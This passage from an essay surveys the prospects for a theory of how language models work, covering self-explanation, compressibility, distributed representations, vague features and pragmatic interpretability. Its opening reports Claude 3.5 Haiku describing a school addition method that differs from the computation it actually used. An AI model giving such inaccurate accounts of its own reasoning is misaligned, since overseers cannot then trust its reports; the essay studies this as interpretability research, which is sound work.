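Asking a model how it reached an answer may not be a reliable substitute for this work. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit must be 5, and the two combined to give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

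In July 2026, Gurnee and co-authors reported that language models have a shared workspace of verbalisable representations, which are internal states that a model can express in words. If researchers can identify these states, the model's words become a better guide to part of its computation. The addition example suggests that the model cannot describe other parts. Under Harding's criteria, a state that merely accompanies a correct report is weaker evidence than one that, when altered, changes both the report and the later behaviour.

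### Whether a short description exists

Explaining a quarter of the prompts may be only a start, or the rest may resist explanation for a deeper reason. Nguyen worries that networks carry out computations too complex to describe briefly. This worry applies most strongly to language models, because they have to store so many facts that follow no rule. For example, no rule gives "Austin" from "Texas". A theory can state in one line that the model finds the state and then its capital, but to predict the answers it also needs a table of 50 capitals. A complete description of a model that has learned millions of unrelated facts can't be much shorter than a list of those facts.

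This argument shows that a full theory of a language model would be long, but a theory of how the model uses its facts could still be short. Replacing Texas with California worked because the second step of the computation was the same for both states. The two-step procedure can be described briefly, and the table of capitals is a particular condition that the theory takes as given, like the training pictures in the theory of image generators.

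How much remains incompressible also depends on the accuracy one demands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote an interpretability researcher's saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". An explanation of every decimal place would have to include a lot of noise. A coarse account is enough for steering a model roughly, but not for guaranteeing its behaviour.

The weakness of this reply is that some rare behaviour matters a great deal. A coarse theory might be right about nearly everything a model writes and still leave out the one circumstance in which the model does something dangerous. Nobody can tell in advance whether the behaviour that a theory treats as noise includes such a case.

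### Meaning spread across the whole network

Another objection is that the parts of a network may have no meaning of their own. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, considers the view that a network's contents are fully distributed, so that every weight takes part in representing everything and only the function as a whole represents anything. On this view, changing one weight alters the representation of everything else, and retraining on a slightly different dataset gives every unit a different role. Duede concludes that there is no good reason to expect individual units to have a definite meaning.

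Duede asks whether the parts of a network correspond to parts of the world, so that a scientist could, for example, learn chemical mechanisms from the weights of a network trained on chemical data. This is a narrower question than whether a theory is possible. How the network reaches its outputs is a separate question, and Duede allows that some methods give limited, local answers to it. Still, if no part of a network did anything identifiable, researchers in mechanistic interpretability would have nothing to find.

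Duede illustrates full distribution with the Fourier transform, in which changing a signal at one point changes every frequency. But the transform can also describe something spread out in simple terms. A musical note lasts through thousands of measurements of air pressure, none of which means anything alone, yet its Fourier transform may have a single peak. Similarly, in the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, a few frequencies described work spread over hundreds of neurons. The networks all used the same method, although which frequencies each one used was accidental in just the way Duede describes.

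A model that spreads its work over many units may therefore still have a simple description, but researchers have to find the right quantities first. The Texas features are evidence that some suitable quantities exist in a language model, since changing them altered the state and left the request for a capital intact. Researchers do not know whether such quantities exist for most of what the model does. The search by Méloux and colleagues in tiny networks suggests that, even where they do, several incompatible descriptions may fit.

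### Defining a dog

A third difficulty, which Simon raises, is that nobody can write down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using only pixel values, which is why people train networks for the task. The features that interest people most in a language model, such as deception or politeness, are no easier to define. Learning mechanics leaves questions about such features to mechanistic interpretability, which Simon thinks is still largely qualitative because the features are so hard to define.

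An undefined word weakens a theory's predictions. To apply the theory that a feature responds to dogs, someone has to judge whether a new picture contains a dog, and different judges may disagree about a wolf or a cartoon. The term "disorganised tumour" caused the same problem for Schirris and colleagues. A researcher could define the dog feature exactly, as a certain direction in the activations, but would then have to run the network to find out whether it is active for a new picture.

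A vague theory can still be tested when the cases are clear. Everyone agrees that Sacramento is the capital of California, so the experiment on the Texas features had a definite result. Biology also works with terms such as "species" that have no exact mathematical definition. But vague terms rule out a theory in which every prediction can be calculated from stated assumptions.

### Explanatory optimism

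Even if people had a description of a model, they might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine two overlapping sets of concepts, those that a machine uses and those that people already have. People can learn some of the machine's other concepts with effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call any that people can never learn "alien concepts", and interpretability will fail if a model's behaviour depends on many of them.

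Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism has a strong and a weak version. Under the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, given enough time and aids such as notes and good explanations. The weak version claims this only for most of the important behaviour. They do not define the class of complexity or argue that either version is true. They call for others to state the conjecture precisely and try to prove or refute it.

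Perhaps any mind of a certain kind can understand any other of that kind, just as any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. This analogy is the closest thing to support for the principle. But one computer may need an enormous program to imitate another, so even if the principle were proved, the explanations might still be very long.

### Regularities across models

Better evidence for a theory of large models comes from simple properties shared by networks that differ in almost every weight. Simon cites work showing that the more accurately a language model predicts text, the more similar its internal representations are to those of models trained on images. Another study found that each layer of a language model reduces a measure of its prediction error by about the same factor. If each layer multiplied the error by 0.9, for example, 20 layers would reduce it to about 12 per cent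 of its starting value.

Behaviour that many networks share can depend only on what those networks have in common, so a theory of that behaviour can leave out the details of each network. This gives Simon good reason to expect short theories of shared behaviour. How much networks share is less certain, and Simon acknowledges recent work in which the apparent convergence of representations depended crucially on how researchers measured similarity. The argument also does not apply to behaviour peculiar to one model, which may include the failures that its users most want to predict.

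Simon also argues that a theory can be useful long before it covers a whole language model. One example concerns the batch size, the number of training examples a computer processes before each change to the weights. A theory that treats training as a continuous process with random noise implies that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, while halving the number of steps, should leave the path of training almost unchanged. For a common family of methods that adjust the step for each weight, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch size means multiplying the learning rate by about 1.4. An engineer can use these rules without knowing anything about what the model will learn.

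Such partial theories are derived and testable, and they apply to large models as well as small ones. But like scaling laws, they mostly describe how training proceeds, and together they don't necessarily form a theory of what a model does.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Simon describes a recent split among interpretability researchers between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific theory of trained networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. Google DeepMind's interpretability team stated the pragmatic position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team wrote that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It planned to choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and to judge its methods by measurable results on tasks that stand in for those problems.

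The pragmatic view has the advantage of quick feedback. A test can show whether a method for detecting harmful requests beats simpler methods, whereas an elegant account of a model's features may turn out to be wrong or useless. The pragmatic view also fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's point that the right precision for an explanation depends on what people want to do with it.

The disadvantage of the pragmatic approach is that without an explanation, nobody can tell when a remedy will stop working, as the British navy discovered with lemons. A detector that passes every available test could fail on a new model or a new kind of request. The pragmatic and ambitious approaches can still support each other, because practical failures show which explanations are missing, and pragmatic researchers can use any partial theory that ambitious ones produce.

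### Whether AI systems will find the theory first

Simon gives three replies to the view that the dispute will soon be irrelevant because AI systems will understand themselves before people do. First, theory is already useful, so work on it is worthwhile in the meantime. Second, breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI working alone. Third, unless people are willing to trust AI systems to police themselves, some people will need a theory they can follow in order to oversee those systems.

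The second reply is a forecast, and Simon offers little evidence for it. The third is stronger because it holds no matter who finds the theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fear a future where people live with technology based on knowledge that no human has, and they see interpretability as a way for people to learn what machines discover. If their conjecture is true, an AI system that found a theory of language models could teach it to us.

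If the conjecture is false, people could still run a network and compare its behaviour with a prediction, and they could use a simple program to check a formal proof that no person could read. The first check would show whether the prediction was right in the cases tested, and the second whether a stated property had been proved. Neither would show which other properties were worth investigating.
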